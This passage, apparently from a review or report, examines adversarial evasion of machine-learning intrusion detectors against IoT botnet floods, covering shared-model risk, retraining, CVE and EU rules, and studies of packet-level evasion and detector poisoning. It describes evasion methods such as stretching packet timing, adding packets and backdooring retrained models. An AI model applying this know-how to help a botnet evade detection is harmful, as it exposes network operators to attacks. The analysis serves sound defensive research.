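It may apply less strongly to traffic than to images, however. An image model learns its own features from thousands of pixels, whereas the designers of a network detector usually choose a few dozen features by hand. If they realise that evenness is easy to fake, they can leave it out. Comiter acknowledges that some systems rely heavily on human-designed features, but warns that attackers may be able to fool those too. Designers would have to recognise every fragile feature, and removing one that predicts well could increase false alarms.

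### Many networks with one model

"Systemic" can also mean, as in banking, that one failure can bring down many institutions at once. Comiter calls this risk in AI "monoculture". If a company sells the same trained model to many customers, an attack that works against one customer's copy works against all the copies.

Suppose 100 networks each run a detector that misses a certain attack with probability 0.1. The expected number of misses is 10 whether or not the networks share a model, but the range of outcomes is very different:

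| Outcome | 100 independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of networks that miss the attack | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no network misses it | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance that at least 20 networks miss it | 0.2% | 10% |
| Chance that all 100 networks miss it | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10% |

The number of misses falls between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time with independent models, but it is always either 0 or 100 with a shared model.

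The difference matters for a botnet because a flooding attack needs many devices. If the operator needs infected cameras on at least 50 of these networks, independent detectors will practically never let enough cameras through, while the shared detector will do so one time in ten.

The attacker can also keep trying new variations of the attack. Suppose each variation has an independent 10% chance of evading any given model. Against a shared model, the attacker needs ten attempts on average to find a variation that works on all 100 networks. Against independent models, the attacker needs about ten attempts for each network, or 1,000 in total. A shared model may also let the attacker get feedback, because anyone who can buy the same product can test traffic against it in private.

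Real detectors probably fall between the two columns. Separately trained models are not fully independent if their developers used the same public recordings and similar features, and customers of one company don't necessarily share a trained model. Two offices that install N-BaIoT, which trains a separate autoencoder for each device, have the same software but different models, though the models may be similar if both offices own the same type of camera.

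Sharing a model also has advantages. Comiter points out that a single provider may be able to spend more on protecting its model than many separate companies could, and those companies could not easily pool their expertise. A provider could also send an improved model to all its customers at once.

The two meanings of "systemic" are independent. With a shared model, even an ordinary software bug would endanger every customer. Fragile features would remain a problem even if every office trained its own detector from scratch.

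### What a patch does and what retraining does

Developers patch ordinary software by finding the faulty code, correcting it, testing the change and releasing a new version. Customers can then check their version number to see whether they are safe. Apache 2.2.31, for example, has a known flaw that a later version removes. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, call such a patch a fix because it removes the vulnerable code. A mitigation, such as blocking outside access to a vulnerable file-sharing service, leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less damaging.

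A developer who learns that altered flood traffic evades a detector may find no faulty code to correct, since the program computed the score as designed. The developer can collect the altered flows, label them malicious and retrain the model. Retraining moves the boundary between malicious and benign traffic, but the attacker can then look for a way across the new one.

Suppose retraining the linear detector changes only the last term of its formula, from −0.3 to −0.2. The altered flow that used to score zero now scores 0.1, so the detector flags it. But the original flow's score rises only from 0.34 to 0.44, and the attacker can still evade the detector by changing each feature by just over 0.275 instead of 0.2125. The flow then delivers packets at about a quarter of its original rate, compared with a third before. The new detector also raises a false alarm for every benign flow that used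 to score between −0.1 and zero.

In Spring and colleagues' terms, retraining is a mitigation, although the developer may well describe it to customers as a fix. It still has some value, because if every round forces the botnet operator to send a weaker flood, evasion may eventually stop being worthwhile, even if the flaw cannot be removed.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) describes the practical difficulties of fixing a model's weaknesses. Retraining can be expensive, can make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and sometimes isn't feasible. A model that its owner keeps updating with new data may gain and lose weaknesses from one version to the next. If many devices run locally adjusted versions of a central model, an attack or a fix that works on one may fail on another. Developers may therefore leave a model with a known weakness in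 service.

Companies sometimes treat retraining as a patch. Spring and colleagues note that Apple closed a reported flaw in Face ID in 2019 by improving the underlying models. Apple published no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the new models resist a wide range of attacks or only the reported one.

### Identifiers, severity scores and disclosure

Security teams track flaws mainly through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. The list had about 140,000 entries by August 2020. A flaw without an identifier is easy to overlook. Spring and colleagues explain that when U.S. rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" in practice means having a CVE identifier.

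VU#425163 has no CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if it received one, and concluded that the rules of the time seemed to support assigning it. The cryptographic algorithm MD5 was a precedent, having received an identifier for a weakness in its design. But a standards body maintains MD5's specification, whereas nobody owns gradient descent, so it was unclear who would be responsible for a fix. The entry would stay open indefinitely, and every product that used the algorithm would probably inherit it. Several of the authors and their CERT/CC colleagues thought the problem belonged in a catalogue of general weaknesses instead. The paper makes no final recommendation.

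The flaw was also hard to score, because scorers using the usual severity scale must assume the reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can have almost any use. Spring and colleagues assumed that an attacker could reach the model over a network, without a password or any action by a user. They also assumed that the model might be steering a car, which the attacker could crash. This gave the flaw a score of 10.0, the highest possible. They doubted that this was reasonable and suspected that the scale was at fault. The flaw's published score is 0, but only because nobody filled in the form. An office can't use either score to judge how easily an infected camera could evade its detector.

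Disclosure normally gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before the public learns of a flaw, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to publish without warning anyone. It is often unclear whom they should warn, since vendors seldom reveal which algorithms their products use. Comiter observes that few people know about a flaw in ordinary software and the fix is generally easy, while the flaw in machine learning is public and nobody knows how to fix it.

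Musser and colleagues reported that specialists from industry, universities and government at a July 2022 workshop agreed that existing procedures were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities and saw no need for a separate set. The workshop's report nevertheless advises organisations to assume that AI models have inherent vulnerabilities that are "difficult if not impossible to patch". This is close to CERT/CC's position, but the support is not fully independent because Jonathan Spring co-wrote the CERT/CC note, the 2020 paper and the workshop report.

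The current CVE rules make an identifier for evasion less likely. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026, advise against treating a way past "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. The exceptions are a detection technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific flaw in how a product implements the technique. The rule doesn't mention machine learning, but a network detector that misses some attacks fits the description well. A detector that catches 99% of unaltered attacks is hard to call fundamentally ineffective, although someone who thinks attackers can always evade it might argue that it is.

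Other rules favour assigning an identifier. The organisations that assign them must not refuse one solely because a product uses machine learning, and they should assign one whether or not a fix exists. If they can't reach a clear decision, they should lean towards assigning one. The outcome for a particular detector would therefore depend on who judged the case.

Specific flaws in detectors do receive identifiers. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a vulnerability database page, lists a 2023 flaw in Snort, a detection engine that mainly compares traffic with written rules. The flaw let a remote attacker bypass customers' policies on several Cisco products. The entry could name both the engine and the products.

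NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* agrees that machine-learning systems as a class are susceptible to adversarial inputs, but argues for the opposite conclusion, that individual models should not receive CVE identifiers. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, reasons that because the weakness is shared, an identifier for one model would tell users nothing they could act on. In its view the fault lies in the surrounding application, which should control who can query the model and watch for malicious inputs. It compares this to a database that carries out a harmful command because a website failed to check what a visitor had typed.

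The comparison works poorly for a network detector. A website can reject suspicious input before it reaches the database, but the detector exists to decide which traffic is suspicious. Any filter placed in front of it to remove malicious traffic would be another detector with the same problem. NVIDIA's advice still makes sense for an online service that attackers could query thousands of times.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs a catalogue of general weaknesses, in which *CWE-1039* covers automated recognition that fails to handle adversarial inputs. MITRE added the entry in 2018 and last updated it in April 2026. The entry lists "automated cyber defense" among the targets and isn't limited to neural networks, so it covers random forests too. But MITRE partly blames developers for using too little training data or testing too little, which makes the weakness sound more like poor workmanship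 than an unavoidable result of the method. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, more data of the same kind would not remove the weakness, because the fragile features would still predict the label.

Few entries on the CVE list concern adversarial evasion. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a set of AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 0.52%, or about 670, involved adversarial attacks on AI, and another 1.05% were conventional flaws in the software and components used to build AI systems. The 670 include several kinds of attack, so fewer must concern the evasion of network detectors. The small number is only weak evidence that evasion is rare, because a weakness common to thousands of models might receive one identifier or none.

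### What European law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to evasion, meaning inputs designed to make a model err. An explanatory passage in the Act also lists adversarial attacks on trained models among the threats, and says that providers of high-risk systems should take suitable security measures. The Act doesn't require providers to prove that evasion is impossible.

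An ordinary network detector is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The most relevant category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but the Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's draft guidelines make the same exclusion, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Commission treats an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but a detector that only monitored the same building's network for infected cameras would fall outside the category.

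If a system detected attacks and also controlled the pressure in a water main, its provider could not easily claim that it was "solely" for cybersecurity. A detector could also be high-risk if it were part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device.

Even then, the duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. That group includes AI in critical infrastructure. The Slovenian communications regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* and notes that some high-risk rules won't start until 2028.

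A European technical standard is more likely to cover an ordinary detector. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, was published by the telecommunications standards body ETSI and applies to AI systems in general, including deep neural networks. It is not aimed at researchers who build systems only for study and never deploy them. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors, which includes evasion. The standard's 13 principles call for developers and operators to assess threats, test their systems, monitor how they behave and maintain "security updates, patches and mitigations".

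ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Companies can therefore use it for a network detector now, but European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. An office that wants its supplier to follow this one would normally have to write it into the purchase agreement.

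## The case that evasion is rarely practical

Under ETSI's standard, suppliers are expected to assess threats, and some researchers would rank evasion low among them. These researchers accept that models rely on fragile patterns, but they doubt that a real attacker could exploit those patterns by sending network traffic, or would bother to when simpler methods work.

The fullest statement of this view is elShehaby and Matrawy's *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2026. They reviewed studies published since 2022 and concluded that few assume an attacker who could plausibly exist.

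### What the attack tree requires

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into requirements. Here the goal is to get malicious traffic past a machine-learning detector, and the tree has two main branches. A feature-space attacker edits the numbers that the model receives, while a traffic-space attacker changes the packets from which the detector computes those numbers.

| Requirement | Branch | Possible source | elShehaby and Matrawy's assessment |
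|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the feature values | Feature-space | Control of the detector's software | Highly impractical for an outsider |
| Access to the packets | Traffic-space | Control of a sending device | More feasible |
| Knowledge of which features to change | Both | An insider, or a guess based on public datasets | Insider help is highly unlikely; guessing may work |
| Current knowledge of the model | Both | An insider, direct queries, indirect signs of its behaviour, or similar training data | The first two are doubtful; the others may be feasible |
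| Packets that remain valid and harmful | Traffic-space | Changes that respect the protocol and the attack | Uncertain, because studies seldom check |
| Packets that produce the intended feature values | Traffic-space | Working backwards from features to packets | Difficult |

Feature-space evasion is rarely practical because it requires changing feature values inside the detector, and an attacker who could do that would already control it. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker with that much access could try changes until one worked, and that machine learning would no longer be the main problem.

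The traffic-space branch is easier to start, but it has most of the same requirements as the feature-space branch. An infected camera gives a botnet operator control over packets and little else. To craft packets that produce particular feature values, the operator still needs to know which features the model uses and how it responds to them.

### Obstacles in the features and the packets

elShehaby and Matrawy also sort the practical obstacles into three groups: what the attacker knows, where the attacker makes the change, and whether the model keeps changing.

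An organisation that builds its own detector can keep the design private. Even a detector that anyone can buy may have different settings on each network. Many experiments described as black-box give the attacker the target's list of features or the way it scales them, and elShehaby and Matrawy think these experiments should not be called black-box.

The features a detector uses are hard to change slightly. A flag is either on or off, and a protocol number can't rise by 0.1. Some features describe the target's replies and others depend on one another, so the attacker can freely alter only a few. elShehaby and Matrawy regard these constraints as a natural defence.

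An attacker who finds feature values that fool the model must also create packets that produce them, which may be impossible. Padding a packet to raise the average size also raises the byte count, which may make the model more likely to flag the traffic. Other changes break the attack itself. The receiving machine rejects a packet with a faulty header, and altering the text of an SQL injection, a database command hidden in ordinary input, will probably stop it working.

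That last obstacle matters less for botnets, because the contents of a packet in a UDP flood usually do nothing except take up bandwidth.

Recent research still tends to avoid these difficulties. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* edits scaled feature values and leaves the extra constraints of real traffic to future work, although it argues that an attacker could plausibly make changes of that size. Even elShehaby and Matrawy, in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), give the attacker full knowledge of the model, which they admit is deliberately generous. They reason, soundly, that a detector that withstands the strongest attacker should also withstand weaker ones. But a detector that fails such a test might still be safe from everyone who is likely to attack it.

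### Three routes that might work

elShehaby and Matrawy found three routes that a real attacker might manage, though they keep the word "practical" in quotation marks. The simplest is to change packets blindly. In a 2024 study by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, the attacker added up to 100 random bytes to some packets without knowing anything about the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this the most practical kind of attack, but it affects some models and not others, and it can even make malicious traffic easier to detect.

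An attacker could also watch for indirect signs of how the detector is reacting, such as slower responses or dropped packets, as Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini proposed in 2025. But these signs also vary with network load. Collecting enough of them takes time, and an administrator may notice the device first.

The attacker's remaining option is to train a substitute model on traffic captured by infected machines, as in *Adv-Bot* (Debicha et al., 2023). elShehaby and Matrawy object that the attacker in *Adv-Bot* has half of the target's training data, far more than anyone could expect to collect by listening to a network. An adversarial example that fools the substitute may also not fool the target.

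### The retraining experiment

Detectors need regular retraining because traffic changes. elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether retraining also spoils an attack prepared against an earlier version of the model.

They built three detectors using CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the public dataset from their study of network depth. The detectors were an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, a convolutional network (which applies small filters to neighbouring inputs) and a linear support vector machine. They balanced the training data between benign and malicious flows and kept a fifth of the selected records for testing.

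The dataset is divided by day, so they retrained each detector daily for three days. Each time, they combined the new day's records with those from earlier days, shuffled them and drew a random sample. Including earlier records helps a model retain what it learned from them. The training data contained no adversarial examples.

The attacker had complete knowledge of the model on the first day and could edit feature values directly. elShehaby and Matrawy computed changes with three gradient methods, then tried them on that day's model and on the models retrained one and two days later. The detection rates were:

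| Detector | Attack | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Fast gradient sign | 100% | 51.3% | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Neural network | Projected gradient descent | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Neural network | Basic iterative | 100% | 50.1% | 89.5% | 86.3% |
| Convolutional network | Fast gradient sign | 100% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
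| Convolutional network | Projected gradient descent | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Convolutional network | Basic iterative | 100% | 93.9% | 96.9% | 98.7% |
| Support vector machine | Each of the three | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

(The 89.6% in the first row is probably a misprint, since the accuracy for the same test implies about 94%.)

The neural network recovered most of its detection rate after one retraining that used no information about the attack. Between 10% and 12% of the altered malicious flows still evaded detection. If one flagged flow is enough to isolate an infected camera, such a low success rate is of little use to a botnet operator who needs the camera to send many flows.

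Projected gradient descent reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 58.4%, but the network still detected 92% of malicious flows. elShehaby and Matrawy had also altered the benign test flows, and the network wrongly flagged about three quarters of them. A botnet operator cannot control other people's traffic and has no reason to cause alarms, so the drop in accuracy greatly overstates the evasion.

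The support vector machine's recovery, from 0% to 100%, is harder to interpret. The best direction for evading a linear model depends only on the signs of its weights. If the old changes had no effect, one day's data must have altered the weights a great deal, possibly because the recordings contain different attacks on different days. An office whose traffic varies little from day to day might gain less from retraining.

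The benefit did not keep growing, as the neural network did slightly worse two days later than one day later under two of the attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that an outdated attack becomes comparable to random noise, but they did not report results for random changes of the same size, which would have tested this.

The paper acknowledges that retraining probably won't affect blind changes, because these don't use the model's gradients. The experiment therefore supports retraining mainly as a defence against an attacker that the rest of the paper considers unrealistic.

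### Cheaper methods and whole systems

Even an attacker who could compute these changes might not want to. Apruzzese, who had led the 2021 study of realistic attackers, wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) with Anderson and other colleagues from universities and companies including Meta. They argued that attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security staff haven't made adversarial machine learning a priority. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples in a public database of AI failures, and presented three case studies.

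In one case, a security company supplied data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. When Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the remaining pages, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

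The sample is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more sophisticated ones. It contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any attack that made a page look convincingly harmless.

Another case study describes Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The outer layers, not all of which use machine learning, block attacks that depend on volume, including repeated queries to the system. Few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. A spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't immediately learn which one blocked a message.

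The remaining case was a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm. A real criminal might well prefer the faster method, but researchers usually judge an attack by how many queries it needs.

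Apruzzese and colleagues then checked 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort. In their poster, they quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought the expensive part was engineering a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, rather than computing an adversarial example.

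*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) comes to a similar conclusion after reviewing supposedly real-world attacks, many of them from a list kept by MITRE. Some wouldn't have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would attack it. The paper argues that defenders can often reduce the risk with measures outside machine learning.

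An office could allow its camera to contact only the manufacturer's servers. A flood aimed anywhere else would then fail, even if the detector missed it. The same rule would be much less practical for an Android television, which has to reach many services and is usually in a home where nobody manages the network.

### The trouble with deploying detectors at all

More than a decade earlier, Sommer and Paxson had asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why researchers wrote so much about anomaly detection while so few working networks used it. They answered that intrusion detection is a poor fit for machine learning. Learning methods are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at finding something new. Ordinary traffic also varies so much that most unusual events are harmless, and an analyst who learns only that something is unusual doesn't know what to do about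 it.

A detector's mistakes also matter more than a bad book recommendation from an online shop, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. The hypothetical detector described earlier catches 99% of malicious flows and flags 0.7% of benign ones. If one flow in 10,000 is malicious, only about 1.4% of its alarms are real.

Sommer and Paxson recognised evasion as a risk but thought it less pressing for most networks. Exploiting a particular model takes time and expertise, and most attackers attack whatever they find vulnerable.

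The argument about false alarms partly supports the sceptics, since nobody needs to evade a detector that its owners have switched off. But owners may raise the alarm threshold instead, and then malicious traffic needs a smaller change to get through. The claim that few networks use machine-learning detectors also describes the situation in 2010, and these detectors have become much more common since.

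### What could change

The argument that evasion takes too much effort depends on today's incentives. Attackers will use easy tricks as long as they work, but if defenders block them, a more difficult attack may become worthwhile. The engineering effort can also fall quickly once somebody publishes a tool, as it did when Mirai's source code became public.

Evasion also doesn't require gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead use a random search, like the one described earlier for decision trees. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that attackers got more than a million phishing emails past filters by hiding harmless text in them. Evasion could therefore be common even if Apruzzese and colleagues are entirely right about gradients. They also concede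 that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

Retraining also gives the attacker a chance to poison the model. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, studied a detector that stores examples of old traffic and mixes them into each update, much as elShehaby and Matrawy's detectors did. Flipping stored labels, with a poisoning budget of 1%, reduced its accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%.

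Anyone would notice a collapse like that, but a backdoor is harder to spot. The attacker adds training examples that share an unusual timing pattern and are labeled benign, so the model learns to classify traffic with that pattern as benign. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but 95% to 100% of flows with the pattern evaded detection.

Both attacks need false labels in the stored data. An infected camera can control its own timing, but it can't write labels. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested models that consult a set of labelled flows whenever they classify a new one. On CIC-IDS2017, falsely labelling ten of 2,000 flows was enough to create a backdoor that worked at least 96% of the time. But when the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled flows went into the set, accuracy did not fall consistently, even when the attacker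 chose a fifth of them.

Correct labels are hard to get, though, and some systems train on their own predictions instead. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that got worse as it retrained on unverified labels. A network detector that worked this way would label a missed flood benign and then train on that label, which could make the next evasion easier.

Some of the sceptics' premises hold on any network, such as the arithmetic that links the packet counts in a flow record. Their other main premises are empirical: that altered traffic usually stops working, that attackers can't learn enough about the detector, that models change faster than attackers can adapt, and that easier methods will remain good enough. These could be true of a well-run office but not of a home network, or could stop being true within a few years.

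### Four points of dispute

Neither view is simply a denial of the other. A weakness can be present in every model and still be hard to exploit. The two views part on four questions:

1. Can an attacker send working traffic that produces the altered feature values? Most experiments edit the numbers directly, and the sceptics think much of their success would disappear if the researchers had to send packets.
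2. How much does the attacker need to know? Sceptics point to hidden features and missing feedback. If separately trained models share fragile patterns, however, a substitute model could make up for much of that ignorance.
3. Do defences hold against someone who knows about them? elShehaby and Matrawy's retraining worked against an attacker with outdated knowledge who made no attempt to adjust.
4. How closely do the experiments resemble deployed systems? A single model tested on a public recording lacks the other layers that would protect a real network, but it also avoids the false alarms and changing traffic that make real detectors less reliable.

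## Can altered feature values be sent as working traffic?

Suppose an infected camera sends 100 packets in 2 seconds, and the detector flags any flow above 40 packets per second. The camera's rate is 50, so the detector flags it. A feature-space attack can change the rate field to 39 and leave the packet count and duration unchanged. The model may well label the altered record benign, but the operator can't send traffic that matches it, because 100 packets in 2 seconds is 50 packets per second.

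A traffic-space attack has to change the packets themselves. If the malware lengthens the gaps between packets so that the same 100 take 2.6 seconds, the rate falls to about 38.5 per second and the detector lets the flow through. The malware can send this flow, but the target receives packets 23% more slowly. To restore the original flood, the operator would need 1,300 cameras for every 1,000 it used before.

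The rate is one of the features that a sender can change only by changing other features. The attacker also can't simply calculate the packets from a desired record, because many sets of packets produce the same record and some records can't be produced by any packets.

### What working traffic has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that apply whenever an attacker has to alter a real object, such as a program or a stream of packets. They wrote mainly about software, but the constraints carry over to a flood from an infected camera:

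| Constraint | What it asks | For the camera's flood |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | What can the attacker change? | The timing, size and number of outgoing packets, but not the target's replies |
| Preserved semantics | Does the altered object still do its job? | Packets still arrive fast enough to overload the target |
| Plausibility | Would it look genuine to a person? | An analyst who opened the recording would notice nothing odd |
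| Robustness to preprocessing | Does the change survive other automatic processing? | No firewall discards the added packets before the detector counts them |

For a flood, preserved function matters most, and it is also the hardest to judge from a flow record.

Pierazzi and colleagues also named the unwanted changes that come with a wanted one, which they call side-effect features. Let z be the original traffic, φ the calculation that turns traffic into features, and T the attacker's change to the traffic. If x is the original list of features and δ the change the attacker wanted, then

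φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η is the side effect. In the camera example, with packets, duration and rate as the features, x is (100, 2, 50) and the attacker wants δ = (0, 0, −11). Stretching the flow gives (100, 2.6, 38.5), so η is (0, 0.6, −0.5). The extra 0.6 seconds may help the attacker if the model associates long flows with ordinary use. It may hurt if the model has learned to recognise attacks that keep connections open for a long time.

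Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a traffic-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same limits. The reverse holds if the attacker can also set every feature to any allowed value by changing the traffic, but flow features cannot be set as freely as the pixels of an image. A successful feature-space attack therefore does not show that real traffic could evade the detector, while an exhaustive search that finds no feature-space attack rules out evasion by real traffic within the same limits. The exact search of trees trained on CIC-IDS2017, described earlier, rules out widespread evasion by any real traffic whose features stay within the bounds searched.

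### Constrained numbers without packets

Many researchers now restrict their feature-space attacks to values that look possible. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) gives two requirements. The altered flow must be valid; for example, the shortest gap between packets can't exceed the longest. It must also be coherent with the attack. A flood with longer gaps may be valid but too slow to overload a server, in which case a model is right to label it benign.

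Vitorino and colleagues tested four tree-based models on Bot-IoT and on IoT-23, a collection of malware recordings from real IoT devices. The attacker could see the model's labels and try up to 30 rounds of changes. Accuracy was calculated on malicious flows only, so it equals the detection rate for models with just two labels. On IoT-23, all four models started above 99%, and the worst affected, XGBoost, fell to 68.4%. On Bot-IoT, LightGBM, another form of gradient boosting, fell to 26.0%. Models that also had to name the type of attack did better on Bot-IoT when the attacker tried to get malicious flows labelled benign. XGBoost still classified 97.1% of malicious flows correctly, and the random forest 87.5%.

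These limits came from the data. For example, a flood's shortest gap could not exceed the largest value recorded for floods of that kind. The limits keep an altered record similar to recorded floods, but they don't show that any set of packets would produce it or that those packets would still overload a server.

Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) describe the output of *NetDiffuser* as adversarial traffic, but it too consists of feature values. The attacker has full knowledge of the model. The method first selects features that are only weakly correlated with the rest, for example 30 of the 77 in CIC-IDS2017. It then adds noise to a recorded flow and rebuilds it with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise step by step. After each step, the method changes the selected features to make a wrong label more likely. The resulting records are statistically much closer to recorded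 traffic than those from the fast gradient sign method.

Weak correlation between two features is poor evidence that a sender can change one independently of the other. The smallest packet in a flow can't be larger than the average packet, even if the two sizes are only weakly correlated across a dataset. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that changing the minimum can affect the average, but consider the link weak enough to ignore. They also give the size of the smallest returning packet as an example of an alterable feature, but the other machine sets that size.

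Their "attack success rate" is the relative loss of accuracy after a separate filter has removed inputs that look adversarial, not the share of detected malicious flows that are reclassified as benign. In one test on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of simulated attacks, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 46.8%, which they report as a success rate of 47.5%. Accuracy was 65.7% without the filter, so the filter reduced it further. These figures don't show how many malicious flows passed as benign. None of the three datasets they used is a recording of an IoT botnet.

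### Hiding an attack by adding packets

Adding material is often the safest way to alter a working attack. Pierazzi and colleagues copied code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones until a detector accepted them, leaving the original malicious code intact. This took a few minutes per app on average. Malware on a camera can likewise send extra packets along with all of its attack packets. But extra packets can only raise a count, and a flood usually stands out because its counts are already too high.

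Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, combined added packets with changes in timing. Their attacker knows nothing about the detector's model and gets no feedback from it, but may know which features it uses. The attack has two steps. A pair of neural networks, trained against each other on ordinary and malicious traffic, first finds feature values f* that look benign but stay close to those of the original attack. A search program then tries many versions of the real traffic, recomputes the features each time and keeps the version that comes closest to f*:

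minimise the distance between E(t′) and f*, subject to t′ ∈ M(t)

Here t is the original traffic, t′ is an altered version, E is the attacker's copy or imitation of the detector's feature calculation, and M(t) is the set of versions that should still work. The search can change the gaps between packets and insert packets that the target will ignore, within limits on extra packets and extra time. It cannot delete or reorder the original packets.

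Han and colleagues tested six kinds of attack, including a port scan, a DDoS attack and Mirai traffic recorded for Kitsune. In half of the cases, more than 97% of the attack traffic evaded Kitsune. This is good evidence that evasion remains possible when an attacker has to work with packets. It is weaker evidence about floods, because a flood that uses up a large time budget loses much of its force.

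In *AdIoTack*, Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili attacked a live network, which they believed was a first against a machine-learning IoT detector. Their testbed had nine consumer devices. The attacker controlled another machine on the same network and used the devices as reflectors, sending them packets with the target's address forged as the sender so that they replied to the target.

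The detector was a random forest trained only on harmless traffic. Every minute, it used 16 packet and byte counts for each device to predict which device had produced them, and it treated low confidence as a sign of attack. The attacker had complete knowledge of the forest and searched it for combinations of counts that included a large reflection attack but still looked like the right device. The search excluded impossible combinations, such as ten packets totalling at most 100 bytes, since ten Ethernet frames are at least 640 bytes. The attacker then sent the extra packets needed to reach one of the remaining combinations, which added an overhead of about 2% for one type of reflection and 14% for the other.

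Pashamokhtari and colleagues report live-trial results for three devices over 35 minutes. The forest missed the altered attack in every minute but one, when a network disruption lost some of the packets. It flagged an attack of the same size once the extra packets stopped.

The attack worked without lowering any of the high counts, and the attacker only had to adjust the others. If a tree's highest threshold for a count is 100, then 1,000 packets and a million packets have the same effect on its output. A forest trained only on quiet devices is unlikely to have higher thresholds.

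Three of the nine devices could not be attacked live. One camera's own traffic exceeded a limit in every available combination, and the attacker could not remove packets. Attacks on the other two failed because of how the devices and the router handled the forged traffic. When the attacker was 30 seconds out of step with the detector's one-minute cycle, the success rate against a motion sensor fell from 100% to 23%, but it hardly changed for a Chromecast.

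Each device reflected about 1,000 packets a minute. In Pashamokhtari and colleagues' example, these total 74,000 bytes a minute, or roughly 10 kilobits per second. The average device in the record flood of 2025 would have sent about 800 to 3,000 times as much. But a larger reflection attack might also have evaded the forest, because some of the affected counts had no upper limit.

Pashamokhtari and colleagues then added the missing limits, using the largest count seen for each device in training. The corrected forest detected 92% of the altered attacks, and the largest attack that it missed had 636 packets a minute. Increasing the maximum tree depth from 8 to 20 also reduced the number of usable combinations found for one of the attacks from 37 to zero, although the search was not exhaustive, so some may remain. The paper gives the original forest's false-alarm rate as 9% in one place and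 0.09% in another, so it is hard to say whether that detector would have been practical to run.

### Changing only the timing

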